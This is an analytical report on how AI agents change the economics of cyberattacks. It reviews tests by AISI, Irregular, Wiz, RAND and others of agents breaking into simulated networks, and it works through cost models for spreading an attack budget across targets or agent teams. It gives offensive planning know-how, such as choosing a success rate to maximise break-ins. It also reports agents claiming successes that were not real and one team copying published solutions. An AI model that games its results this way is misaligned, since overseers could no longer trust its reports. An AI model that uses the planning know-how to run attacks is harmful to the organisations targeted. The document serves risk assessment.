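*Offense at Scale*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, uses the term "attacker scarcity" for the shortage of expert attackers before AI agents. In its example, an expert is unlikely to attack a software company with 50 employees because experts are few and have more valuable targets, so the company can get by with weak defences. Larger companies benefit too, since they can plan for a limited number of serious attacks. Irregular argues that agents undermine both assumptions if they speed up the steps that used to require an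 expert, even when a person still directs the operation.

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that a low success rate hardly matters to an attacker who can try thousands of targets at little cost. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) put the model cost of one full run of its prototype at about $0.70, at a time when average ransom payments exceeded $2 million, and concluded that smaller victims would become profitable. But the $0.70 covers only the cost of an attempt (c). It does not account for the probability of success (p), which real defences would lower, or the cost of collecting a ransom.

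### The Irregular and Wiz study

The best-known cost figures come from an experiment Irregular ran with Wiz, a cloud security company. Goldman (2026), in *AI has made hacking cheap. That changes everything for business*, reported that agents solved the experiment's challenges for under $50 in model costs, whereas paying human researchers to find the flaws would cost nearly $100,000.

For *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, Wiz Research and Irregular built ten websites, each with a flaw modelled on a real break-in. An agent had to find the flaw and use it to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. An experienced human tester first solved all ten to make sure they were fair. The companies then tried Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with a harness Irregular had designed for such challenges. All three models solved the same nine.

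The reported costs are per success and include failed runs. Six challenges cost less than $1 each and three cost between $1 and $10. On those three, the agents succeeded in 30 to 60 percent of runs, at around $2 a run, which gives $3.30 to $6.70 per success. The upper limits for all nine add up to $36, so "under $50" seems to be the total for the whole set.

The $100,000 probably comes from bounties, the rewards companies often pay to outsiders who report flaws. The study lists bounties for eight of the ten flaws, and they add up to $92,300, including $12,000 for the one no agent solved. A bounty reflects how much a company values learning about a flaw in its own system, not what a person would charge to solve a copy of the problem in a laboratory. The ratio of 2,000 to 1 is therefore weak evidence of how the labour costs compare.

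Wiz and Irregular ran the study and name no outside funder. Both have a commercial interest in the subject, since Wiz sells security products and Irregular works for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but they report the agents' failures in detail.

A challenge is easier to attack than a real company. It always contains a flaw, and the agent knows it has succeeded when it finds the flag. Without flags, the agents exaggerated minor findings and reported successes that weren't real. A company also has staff who may notice an intruder, while nobody was defending these websites. Retrieving a flag ends the challenge, but a criminal who has broken into a company still has to find something worth stealing.

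The study tested one of these differences by giving agents the whole group of websites to search instead of a particular target. The agents solved fewer challenges, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. The study notes that mass scanning requires a separate cost calculation, whereas Goldman's article concluded that every exposed system becomes worth testing.

The companies also used an agent to investigate a real break-in at one of Wiz's customers. It worked for an hour and made about 500 tool calls without finding how the attacker had got in. A human investigator then searched more widely and, in about five minutes, found an exposed administration page that still had its default password.

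These results date from the second half of 2025, about a year before GPT-6.2 Astra's $50 attack on Zero Energy.

### Limits on expansion

A sensible operator attacks the most promising targets first and stops when the expected return on the next one no longer covers the cost of trying. Cheaper attempts make more targets worth attacking, but each further group is worth less than the last. The smart-contract experiment started with 9.4 million contracts deployed over six months, and 2,849 remained after the researchers removed unsuitable ones, including those with less than $1,000 available to trade. Among contracts that real attackers had robbed in 2025, two flaws accounted for 92 percent of everything the agents could have stolen. If other targets are similar, most of those that become worth attacking as costs fall will yield little. Spending more on each target may raise the chance of success,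 but it does not increase the amount available to steal.

Rival attackers take some of what remains. Four days after the agents in the smart-contract experiment found one of their two new flaws, a real attacker used it to steal about $1,000. An anonymous volunteer moved the funds exposed by the other flaw to safety while Xiao and colleagues were still arranging a rescue. An operator who had found the same flaws but waited would have earned nothing from either. Competition should increase as more criminals use the same few models, which are likely to find the same easy targets.

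Patches can remove many targets at once. If a thousand companies use the same flawed program, one update from its developer can protect every company that installs it. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) works out when this makes searching for a flaw pointless. In its model, the attacker's best choice is to give up when

m × μ ≥ v × r ÷ c

where m is the rate at which defenders find flaws, μ the rate at which they repair them, v the value of a flaw to the attacker, r the productivity of the attacker's search and c its cost. If agents make searching ten times cheaper, defenders have to make m × μ ten times larger, for example by both finding and repairing flaws a little over three times faster. Until they reach the threshold, finding flaws faster can make attackers search harder, in order to get there first.

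This limit is weakest for the obscure software that agents make practical to attack. Carlini and colleagues told the browser extensions' developers about the flaws they had confirmed, but only one developer replied and fixed the problem. Xiao and colleagues could not reach the developers of either flawed contract.

The last limit is human work after a break-in. At $20 an attempt, an operator who attacks 10,000 targets spends $200,000 and, with a 2 percent success rate, gets into 200 of them. If checking, negotiating and collecting payment then take 20 hours per victim, the total is 4,000 hours, about a year of full-time work for two people. Running more copies of the agent against new targets would only add to the number of victims waiting to be dealt with.

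In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) identify day-to-day operational work as a key barrier to growth for many criminal businesses. Most cybercrime already relies on ready-made tools, so writing code is a small part of the job. Criminals also have to manage customers, keep servers running and turn the proceeds into usable money while police and internet companies try to stop them. The researchers studied discussions from a collection of more than 100 million posts on criminal forums and chat channels and found little disruption from AI so far. AI had mainly affected areas that were already highly automated, such as social media bots and search result manipulation.

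That evidence also has limits, because the study appeared in March 2026, before Mythos Preview, and did not cover organised crime groups or states. The study predicts that criminals will borrow the administrative tools that ordinary businesses are building with AI. If those tools work, h will fall as well as c, and an operator with the same staff will be able to profit from many more victims.

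## Laboratory tests of spending more compute on one target

An operator who wants to get into one particular network can't make up for a failure by moving on to an easier one. More compute can still help, because the operator can let one copy of the agent work for longer or start fresh copies on the same task until one gets in.

### Letting one copy work longer

The main evidence on longer attempts is AISI's 2026 study *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. The institute built two simulated networks. "The Last Ones" imitates a company network of about 20 machines, and a complete attack on it takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control. "Cooling Tower" imitates an industrial site, where an attack takes 7 steps and passes through ordinary office systems to reach the machinery's controls. In both, the agent starts with access to the network, so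 the tests do not cover breaking in.

AISI tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The two oldest, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, each got ten runs of up to 10 million tokens. Newer models also got five to ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. As in other agent work, most of those tokens are probably reused input.

With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens increased the steps completed by up to 59 percent. Each tenfold increase in tokens added about the same number of steps (a log-linear relationship), and AISI observed no plateau. The operator needed money for more tokens to get these gains, but no special skill.

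For Opus 4.6, the tenfold increase added about six steps, bringing its average to 16 with 100 million tokens. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, announced two months after Opus 4.6 came out, averaged 22 with the same budget. If Opus 4.6 gained another six steps from the next tenfold increase, it would match that average with about a billion tokens. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 at roughly $85, so a billion tokens would cost around $850. That is expensive compared with waiting two months for a better model, but Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, so many operators could only have bought the extra tokens.

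Some steps take longer than others, so the number completed is an imperfect measure of progress. The best single run in the study completed 22 of 32 steps, or 69 percent. By AISI's estimate, those 22 steps would take a human expert about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack, or 43 percent. (AISI's later publications put the whole attack at 20 hours.) The remaining steps would therefore take an expert longer on average, and agents may gain fewer steps per tenfold increase in compute as they reach them. An attacker who needs full control may also gain nothing from completing most of the steps.

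The models did much worse on the industrial network. The most recent models in the study averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of the 7 steps, and no run got past the third.

### When extra tokens stop paying

AISI and Irregular found a similar pattern on shorter, self-contained tasks, where they could measure success directly. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular up to 1,000 turns, and that both compressed the older parts of each agent's record.

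Models released from November 2025 onwards benefited from 10 to 50 times the usual test budget, while older models gained relatively little. In AISI's tests, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, and models solved about 8 percent of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average run at the 50-million limit cost around $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60.

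A larger token budget can turn a failure into a reliable success. AISI normally limits a model to 2.5 million tokens per task when measuring time horizons. Under that limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time. Without the limit, it also solved the sixth every time.

Yet the cost per success falls only up to a point. With a very small budget for each attempt, hardly any attempts succeed, so each success is expensive. A larger budget lowers the cost until most of the extra tokens go to copies that have already made a fatal mistake or are stuck on something they can't solve. Beyond that point the cost rises again, and an operator would do better to stop the copy and start another.

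These experiments used too few runs to estimate success rates precisely, and AISI could not fully separate the model's contribution from the harness's. METR's results suggest that the gains may stop at high budgets for some software engineering tasks.

### Newer models on the same networks

Within months of the study, models began to complete whole attacks.

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
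|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 runs | Not completed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 runs |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | No result published |

The early failures on Cooling Tower are weak evidence of how well the models can attack industrial equipment, because both GPT-5.5, as The Decoder reported, and the first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the office systems that come before that equipment. The result for Kimi K3 comes from a joint British and American assessment that TechInformed covered. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 were nearly completing The Last Ones, according to The Decoder.

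Extra tokens did not help every model get further. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the skill for a particular step or the ability to plan over a long task. DeepSeek V4 Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 100 million tokens cost only $1.19. An operator could run it 71 times for the price of one Opus 4.6 run, but the extra runs would help only if the model sometimes gets past the step where it usually stops.

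AISI's much harder network, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, which succeeded in every completed run, formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen on its networks before.

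GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest attack cost $50, but its median run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours. GPT-6 Astra's median run cost $429 and took 42.6 hours. Because run times vary, an operator could pay for a faster attack by starting twelve copies of GPT-6.2 Astra together and stopping them all as soon as one succeeds. If the runs went as they did in the test and each cost about the same per hour, the attack would take a little over five hours and cost around $600. Each copy would have succeeded alone, but running twelve would save about ten hours compared with the median run.

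Open-weight models are also improving on harder networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on three new networks with stronger security, although neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

### What the test networks lacked

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower contained deliberate weaknesses and had no defensive software. Nobody was watching for intruders, and an agent lost nothing by setting off an alarm. These conditions matter especially for results about larger budgets, because an agent that uses ten times as many tokens takes many more actions. On a real network, each action may reveal the attack, and defenders can also buy more tokens.

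Zero Energy was better secured but still had no security team. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) added an AI defender to a 13-machine network. Claude Opus 4.6 still succeeded, but it took 12 hours, compared with about four in its successful run without a defender.

Company networks can also be far larger than 20 machines. *RangeFactory* (2026) tested agents on 1,148 networks, built by placing 287 attack routes in surrounding networks of different sizes. With the same routes, the success rate was about 10 percentage points lower in the largest surrounding networks than in the smallest, and attacks were 71 to 84 percent longer. Even when given the services to attack and their known flaws, the best model failed on nearly half of the networks.

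Real products are harder still. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes FrontierCyber, a test on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several previously unknown flaws, some in widely used software. But it failed to solve most of the medium and hard challenges, and it solved none in the top category.

### RAND's comparison with human participants

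AISI compares models with estimates of how long an expert would take, whereas RAND could compare them with people who had attempted the same challenges. In RAND's earlier study, novices and more technical participants, some with a security background, had eight hours to work on capture-the-flag challenges, the type that Wiz and Irregular used. They could use leading models from August 2025 for help, but only as chatbots. This help made no statistically significant difference, and participants almost never solved the harder challenges.

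For the follow-up in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. Claude Code solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts with no meaningful security knowledge and stepped in only when a process hung.

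The change between the two studies has at least two causes. The models improved between August 2025 and April 2026, and the newer ones acted on their own, whereas the chatbots could only advise a person. RAND's comparison can't separate these effects, but it does show that extra hours did little for people who lacked the necessary skill, even when they had a chatbot. RAND concludes that anyone able to install Claude Code could now solve the challenges, though these also had no active defenders.

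Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model use another model's earlier progress on the same target, which saved time and money. Testers can prevent this by resetting the target between runs. On a real network, access gained by an earlier copy may still work, so later attempts can start further ahead.

### Repeated attempts

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. When p is instead the average success rate over a set of tasks, real results are usually well below the value this formula gives.

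In *Cyber-Zero*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on simulated hacking sessions and tested it on 192 university-level challenges. It solved 7.7 percent with one try per challenge and 9.6 percent with two. If it had the same 7.7 percent chance on every try at every challenge, two tries would have solved 14.8 percent (1 − 0.923²). The gains from extra tries also shrank as the number of tries approached five.

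This is because the challenges differ in difficulty. The model can solve a few of them nearly every time and most of them almost never. The two published figures imply that a second try would succeed about 75 percent of the time after a success, but only about 2 percent of the time after a failure. The 2 percent rate is the relevant one for an operator, who normally tries again only after a failure.

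Suppose an agent has no chance against 80 of 100 networks and a 50 percent chance per try against each of the other 20. Its average success rate on the first try is 10 percent.

| Tries per network | Networks entered | Formula with p = 10% for all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 15% | 19% |
| 5 | 19% | 41% |
| 10 | 20% | 65% |

After five failures against one network, the operator should conclude that it is almost certainly among the 80.

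Copies of one model share its gaps in knowledge, so using a second model may help, though its gaps can overlap with the first model's. In the experiment by Wiz and Irregular, models from three developers solved the same nine challenges and all failed the tenth. New information about the target, or a tool the first copy lacked, might make another attempt more worthwhile. Zhuo and colleagues studied a small model that is now more than a year old, so their percentages don't apply to current models, but the reason for the shortfall still does.

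The formula works better for repeated runs against a single network, if each run starts afresh and p is known. But p is hard to measure. Three successes in ten runs are consistent with a true success rate from about 7 to 65 percent. Over that range, the chance of at least one success in five attempts rises from 29 percent to more than 99 percent.

On a real network, an attempt may also alert defenders, who then close the way in and end the series. Suppose each attempt has a 10 percent chance of succeeding, a 10 percent chance of alerting defenders in this way, and an 80 percent chance of changing nothing. Even with an unlimited budget, the attacker would get in only half the time.

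### Depth or breadth

An operator who can choose among many targets has to decide how much to spend on each. The log-linear results suggest a way to calculate this. Let c be the spending per target, s the success rate, and b the amount by which s rises for each tenfold increase in c. With a fixed total budget, the number of targets is proportional to 1 ÷ c, so the number of successes is proportional to s ÷ c. This ratio is highest when

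s = b ÷ ln 10 ≈ 0.43b

At that point, spending 1 percent more on each target raises the success rate by 1 percent of its current value, which offsets having 1 percent fewer targets. Spending more than that per target reduces the total number of successes.

To show why evaluators shouldn't rely on small budgets, AISI gave the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 percent with 50 million. If the rise is log-linear, b is about 18 percentage points and the best success rate is just under 8 percent. With a billion tokens to spend, the choices look like this:

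| Tokens per target | Success rate | Targets | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 5% | 500 | 25 |
| 2.9 million | 7.8% | 350 | 27 |
| 10 million | 17.5% | 100 | 17.5 |
| 50 million | 30% | 20 | 6 |

An operator who wants as many break-ins as possible would therefore do best with a success rate below 10 percent. Using enough compute on each target to succeed 30 percent of the time would take four and a half times as much compute per break-in.

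This is a calculation, and no laboratory has observed such a campaign. AISI's main study measured steps completed rather than break-ins, and its success rates come from self-contained tasks. The result also depends on the low end of the curve, where successes are rare and measurements are poor. If the log-linear rise starts from zero, the best budget is always 2.7 times the budget at which successes first appear.

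Operators should spend more compute on each target when an attempt has costs that don't depend on its length. The tests gave agents network access for free, but a criminal might have to buy it. If access costs as much as the model's work, the best success rate doubles to 0.87b. An operator who is running out of suitable targets should also spend more on each one.

The calculation does not apply to an attacker who wants one particular target, such as an intelligence service after the files of a single ministry. Successes elsewhere are worth nothing to it, so it should keep spending on that target as long as the extra chance of success is worth the cost. Under the same log-linear assumption, if success is worth V, it should stop when its spending reaches c = 0.43 × b × V. If V is $1 million and b is 18 percentage points, c is about $78,000, thousands of times the $10 average cost of AISI's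 runs with a 50-million-token limit. The success rate would reach 100 percent at about that level of spending if the log-linear rise continued. In practice, the rate might stop rising much earlier because the agent needed something that more tokens couldn't provide. This may have happened to GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy, where its operator would have done better to wait for GPT-6 Astra.

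## Laboratory tests of several agents working together

An operator can split one attack among several copies of an agent instead of giving every copy the same task. One might map the network while another searches files and a third tests passwords. This could shorten the attack, and no copy would have to keep the whole operation in its context. But the copies have to coordinate, which takes time and tokens.

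### What copies have to coordinate

Somebody has to divide the job into parts that can go ahead separately. When one copy finds a password, the others need to hear about it. They also need to know which machines the team has already searched, or they will search them again. If one copy wants to restart a server while another is reading its files, a rule has to settle who goes first. (In July 2026, OpenAI's agents developed coordination norms of their own.)

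A new copy starts with an empty context, so it has no information about the target. It could read an earlier copy's full record, but a record of 142,000 tokens, the median in vLLM's coding sessions, would fill much of its context before it started work. A 2,000-token summary would take up far less space but leave out more than 98 percent of the record, perhaps including a detail the new copy needs.

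### The cost of messages

A group of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 communication links if every agent talks to every other, but only n if they all report to a coordinator instead. The table assumes that each agent sends one 500-token message per round, either to all the others or to the coordinator.

| Copies | Links, everyone to everyone | Tokens read per round | Links, with a coordinator | Tokens the coordinator reads per round |
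|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 45,000 | 10 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 4.95 million | 100 | 50,000 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 499.5 million | 1,000 | 500,000 |

In a group of 100 copies that all message one another, each copy reads 49,500 tokens per round. After three rounds, the messages alone take up more context than a typical coding session. Using a coordinator avoids this problem for the workers, but a coordinator with 1,000 workers would fill a million-token context window in two rounds.

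Organizing the copies in tiers limits how much each one has to read. If every ten copies report to a leader, and every ten leaders report to a higher leader, no copy in a force of 1,000 has to read more than 5,000 tokens of reports per round. This takes 111 extra copies as leaders, and information from the bottom tier is summarized twice before it reaches the top. Copies can also write their findings to a shared database and look up only what they need, although they may not know what to look for.

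| Arrangement | Speed | Reliability | Dependence on a single point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | Workers may wait for the coordinator | The coordinator can check results, but its mistakes affect everyone | High |
| Tiered | Each level adds delay, but large groups remain manageable | Leaders can check results, but summaries lose detail | Losing a leader stops one branch; losing the top stops overall direction |
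| Peer-to-peer | Quick between two copies, slow when all must agree | Copies can correct one another, but may act on conflicting information | Low |

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) made the most systematic measurements in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested nine models from three developers on six sets of tasks, giving each arrangement of agents the same prompts, tools and computing budget. They tested a hybrid in which agents had a coordinator and could also talk to one another, but they did not test tiers.

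| Arrangement | Average turns per task | Success rate | Rate of coordination failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 7.2 | 46.6% | None possible |
| Independent agents | 11.4 | 37.0% | 0% |
| Peer-to-peer | 26.1 | 47.7% | 3.2% |
| Central coordinator | 27.7 | 46.3% | 1.8% |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 45.2% | 12.4% |

Across these arrangements, the total number of turns (rounds of reasoning and response) grew roughly as the number of agents to the power of 1.7. By that formula, ten agents would need about 157 turns for a job that takes one agent seven turns, but this is an extrapolation because the main experiments used at most four agents. In a smaller test with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven.

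The independent agents did badly partly because the system joined all their answers together, including the wrong ones. An attacker can often check which agent has succeeded and ignore the others.

### Teams and single agents with the same compute

Averaged over all tasks, the teams did about as well as single agents, but results differed greatly between tasks. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator scored 81 percent higher than a single agent. One agent could study regulatory news, another company filings and a third the effects on operations, and the coordinator combined their findings. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, every kind of team scored 39 to 70 percent lower than a single agent, because each step depended on the one before. On command-line tasks, which included some security work, teams of independent agents scored 2 percent higher than a single agent, and centrally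 coordinated teams scored 19 percent lower.

Kim and colleagues also proposed a rule of thumb that adding agents tends to make results worse once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 percent of the time. The rule correctly predicted whether the best team would beat the single agent in 15 of 16 comparisons. However, each comparison used only 20 tasks, and the effect behind the rule is no longer statistically significant after correcting for results that come from the same set of tasks.

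Yang and Shi (2026) tested the rule in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* on about 7,950 simulated customer-service conversations, and it did poorly. The team of agents they tested had a coordinator, an agent that used the database and an adviser on company policy. The team scored 28 points lower on average than a single agent using the same model, and it scored lower even in the two cases where the rule predicted a gain. Without a limit on tokens, the team at best matched the single agent's score, using 5.5 times as many tokens as the single agent typically used.

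This team's design was partly to blame. The coordinator never saw the technical descriptions of the database tools, and the database agent deviated from about three quarters of its orders to change data. The same could happen to a hacking team whose planner doesn't know exactly what its workers' tools can do.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect single agents to do well. A message can't contain more information about the task than the record it summarises, so an agent that has the whole record and uses it perfectly has at least as much information as a team that exchanges messages. In experiments with three families of models, single agents matched or beat teams given the same number of thinking tokens. By the same argument, teams should catch up when a single agent uses a long context poorly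 or when the teams are allowed more compute.

Long intrusions may be such a case, since older models lost track of them. The tasks in Kim and colleagues' study averaged only 4,800 reasoning tokens, so dividing the budget left each agent very little. AISI's simulated attacks had far larger budgets.

On tasks that divide well, teams of agents can use much more compute effectively. *WybeCoder* (2026) tested agents that write programs and prove them correct. For an agent working in sequence, two separate attempts became better than one longer attempt at around 22 calls to the model. For a team that split the proof into smaller goals and shared its progress, that point came at around 1,200 calls. A computer can check each part of a proof immediately, but it can rarely do the same for each step of an intrusion.

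*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) models the choice between spending a fixed budget on one stronger agent and spreading it over many. The choice depends largely on how quickly one agent's returns diminish. AISI saw no plateau up to 100 million tokens, which is a reason to let one agent work longer if the operator can wait. An operator in a hurry might accept a less efficient team that finishes sooner.

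### Teams in security tests

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), which covers 274 papers, finds that most security research still uses single agents. The best controlled comparison of teams of security agents is *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks* (David and Gervais, 2026). David and Gervais ran 600 tests with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4 and Kimi K2 on 20 small programs, each with one flaw. In half of them, the agents could read the source code. A finding counted as confirmed only if the agent also demonstrated the flaw.

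| Arrangement | Flaws confirmed | Cost per confirmed flaw | Median time to a confirmed flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 50.8% | $0.058 | 53 seconds |
| Three independent agents | 64.2% | $0.143 | 112 seconds |
| Three agents that vote | 45.8% | $0.212 | 98 seconds |
| Central planner | 36.7% | $0.115 | 111 seconds |
| Hybrid | 51.7% | $0.155 | 169 seconds |

Three independent agents did best, mainly because they confirmed 53 percent of the flaws without the source code, compared with 33 percent for the single agent. Each run cost about three times as much, so the gain came with more compute. Each additional confirmed flaw cost about $0.47, eight times the single agent's average but still a negligible amount for an attacker.

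The central planner did poorly because it could pursue only its first guess about the flaw, while the single agent could work through its whole list of guesses. This shows the risk of committing a team to one idea too early, but it is weak evidence about coordinators in general. No program was longer than 44 lines, so there was also almost no work to divide among agents.

Teams also did no better than a single agent on a larger target. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* gave Claude Opus 4.6 about eight hours on a 15-machine network containing 27 flags. A single agent, a lead agent with isolated helpers, and a team whose agents could communicate each captured 14 verified flags. The communicating team appeared to have captured 19, but it had looked up published solutions. These are each arrangement's best results, so they don't rule out a modest difference.

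*Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026) compared automated systems for penetration testing, which is authorised hacking to find weaknesses. On easy challenges, most single-agent systems did about as well as the strongest multi-agent ones. The systems also differed in other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of adding agents.

### ARTEMIS on a live network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* describes a more realistic test, a university contest on a network of about 8,000 machines with 12 subnetworks and real users. The researchers paid ten professionals $2,000 each and asked them to spend at least ten hours looking for flaws. The agent system, ARTEMIS, ran for 16 hours, but the researchers counted only the first ten.

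ARTEMIS has a supervisor that keeps a task list and notes, and starts other agents to do the work. A separate component, the triager, checks whether each reported flaw is new, reproducible and within the rules. If the supervisor decides it has finished before time runs out, the system summarises its progress, clears its context and begins another session. Up to eight of the supervisor's agents worked at once, and the average was 2.8.

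This parallelism helped with leads that a person might forget. One professional noticed a vulnerable directory server, planned to come back to it and never did. ARTEMIS assigned an agent to such leads as soon as it found them. But ARTEMIS tended to report a flaw and move on, whereas the best professionals used one flaw to get further into the network. In one case it reported minor problems with a remote-control device and missed that the device gave full control of Windows machines.

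The researchers tested two versions of ARTEMIS. One used GPT-5 throughout, cost $18 an hour and outscored five of the ten professionals. The other used several models in turn as supervisor, came second overall and cost $59 an hour, close to the study's figure of $60 for a professional. GPT-5 outscored only two professionals when it ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so the harness made a large difference. On self-contained challenges, however, ARTEMIS did no better than a simple single-agent harness with the same model, apart from a difference the researchers attributed to chance.

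Because nobody tested ARTEMIS with only one working agent, the study can't separate the effect of parallelism from that of the notes, summaries and checking. Results from an average of 2.8 agents are also weak evidence about teams of hundreds.

### Incalmo and the value of a better harness

In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) changed the harness to see what limited the models' performance. They built 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines. Claude Sonnet 4 reached at least one important machine or set of data in 3 of the 40 networks with the best existing harness, and in 37 with their own harness, Incalmo. Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15.

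With the older harness, the model wrote every command itself and kept all the output in its context. In one run, this output reached 54,000 tokens, including a long list of file paths. With Incalmo, the model only chooses general tasks, such as scanning a network or moving to another machine, and specialised programs carry them out. These programs store their results in a shared database that the model can search, and another program computes possible routes to a target.

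Across ten of the networks, smaller models using Incalmo succeeded on nine, while larger models using the older harness succeeded on two. When the researchers made ten models choose low-level actions again, none succeeded on any of the ten networks. Removing access to the shared information reduced performance less, with each model succeeding on one to five fewer networks.

Incalmo divides work between a planner and several "agents", but most of those agents are ordinary programs with no language model. When Singer and colleagues replaced all of them with copies of Claude Sonnet 3.5, the system failed on all three networks they tried. The experiment therefore strongly supports dividing an attack into well-defined tasks and storing findings outside the context, but offers little evidence that several AI agents work better than one.

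Incalmo also did badly in the ARTEMIS study, where it got stuck exploring the university network and found nothing. The researchers blamed its rigid sequence of tasks. Newer models may need less help from Incalmo. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Claude Opus 4.6 captured flags without it on six of eight networks from the collection used in Incalmo's own tests. The simulated networks had no defenders in either Incalmo's own tests or these tests of Opus 4.6.

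### Why copies share blind spots

Identical copies should be easier to coordinate than people or different models. They all have the same skills, so a coordinator doesn't have to work out what each one can do, and any copy can replace another without adapting to a different way of working. Misunderstandings still happen, as they did in Yang and Shi's customer-service team, whose members all used the same model.

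The disadvantage of running copies of the same agent is that a second copy rarely adds a new skill. In David and Gervais' tests, a single agent confirmed 50.8 percent of the flaws. If three agents had each had that chance on every program, independently of one another, at least one would have confirmed the flaw 88 percent of the time. The actual figure was 64 percent. As with repeated attempts, much of the difference is because some targets are harder than others. For four of the 20 programs, none of the 120 runs produced a confirmed flaw under any arrangement or model. Agents that could read the source code often identified the right kind of flaw in these programs, but none could demonstrate it.

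Similarly, in the university contest, eight of the ten professionals found the flaw that gave control of Windows machines. Finding it required using a graphical screen, which ARTEMIS handled poorly, so starting more of the same agents would not have helped. People can share a weakness too. The professionals gave up on an old server because their web browsers would not load its page, but ARTEMIS broke into it.

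The professionals' other findings were much more varied. Together they found 49 different flaws, most reported by only one or two people, while the most successful individuals found 13 each. A group of identical agents may find fewer different flaws than its size suggests, even if a coordinator gives each one a different part of the network.

Copies can still catch one another's mistakes. In Kim and colleagues' study, adding a coordinator cut the rate at which agents overlooked information they already had from between 16 and 25 percent to 8 percent. But a checker that shares the worker's misunderstanding may approve the mistake. ARTEMIS reported failed logins as successful because the server answered with a code that normally means success. Repeating the login would produce the same code.

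Mixing models has had limited success as a remedy. Kim and colleagues found that mixed teams with a coordinator scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams made up only of the stronger model. In peer-to-peer teams, mixing raised scores by 2 points, mostly because of the stronger model. A second model is most useful when it is about as capable as the first and fails at different things.

### Keeping friendly operations apart

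Coordination helps copies of an agent make progress, and deconfliction keeps them from damaging friendly operations. Even a single planner can interfere with its own work. In one Incalmo run, the small model Claude Haiku 3.5 infected all 15 of a network's outer web servers twice, which wasted 35 minutes. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, an agent defending a server locked itself out by blocking all connections before adding the exceptions it needed.

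The same study compared 30 uncoordinated defending agents, one on each machine, with a single agent that managed all 30 machines. Both arrangements stopped the attacker completely, but only by making every server unreachable, which would also have stopped the work of a real company. With Claude Opus 4.6, the 30 agents cost $63 and the single agent cost $1.31, while with a smaller model each arrangement cost about $2.

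In the university contest, people handled deconfliction. A researcher watched every agent session and could stop it, while the university's IT staff monitored the network and approved suspicious actions that its defences would normally have blocked. The researchers needed to be careful because a large scan can overload a service that people depend on.

A state agency faces a harder problem when its own people already have access to a target's systems. Suppose a human team has spent two years secretly reading a ministry's email, and an agent working for another department attacks the same ministry. If the agent sets off an alarm, the ministry may rebuild its systems and end both operations. The agent might also mistake the human team's software for a rival's and remove it.

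The agency could give every copy a list of machines to avoid, but anyone who obtained one copy's record would then learn of the agency's most secret operations. Each copy could instead have to get permission from a central registry before touching a new machine. This would expose less at a time, but every copy would depend on the registry, and a pattern of refusals could still reveal where the human teams are.

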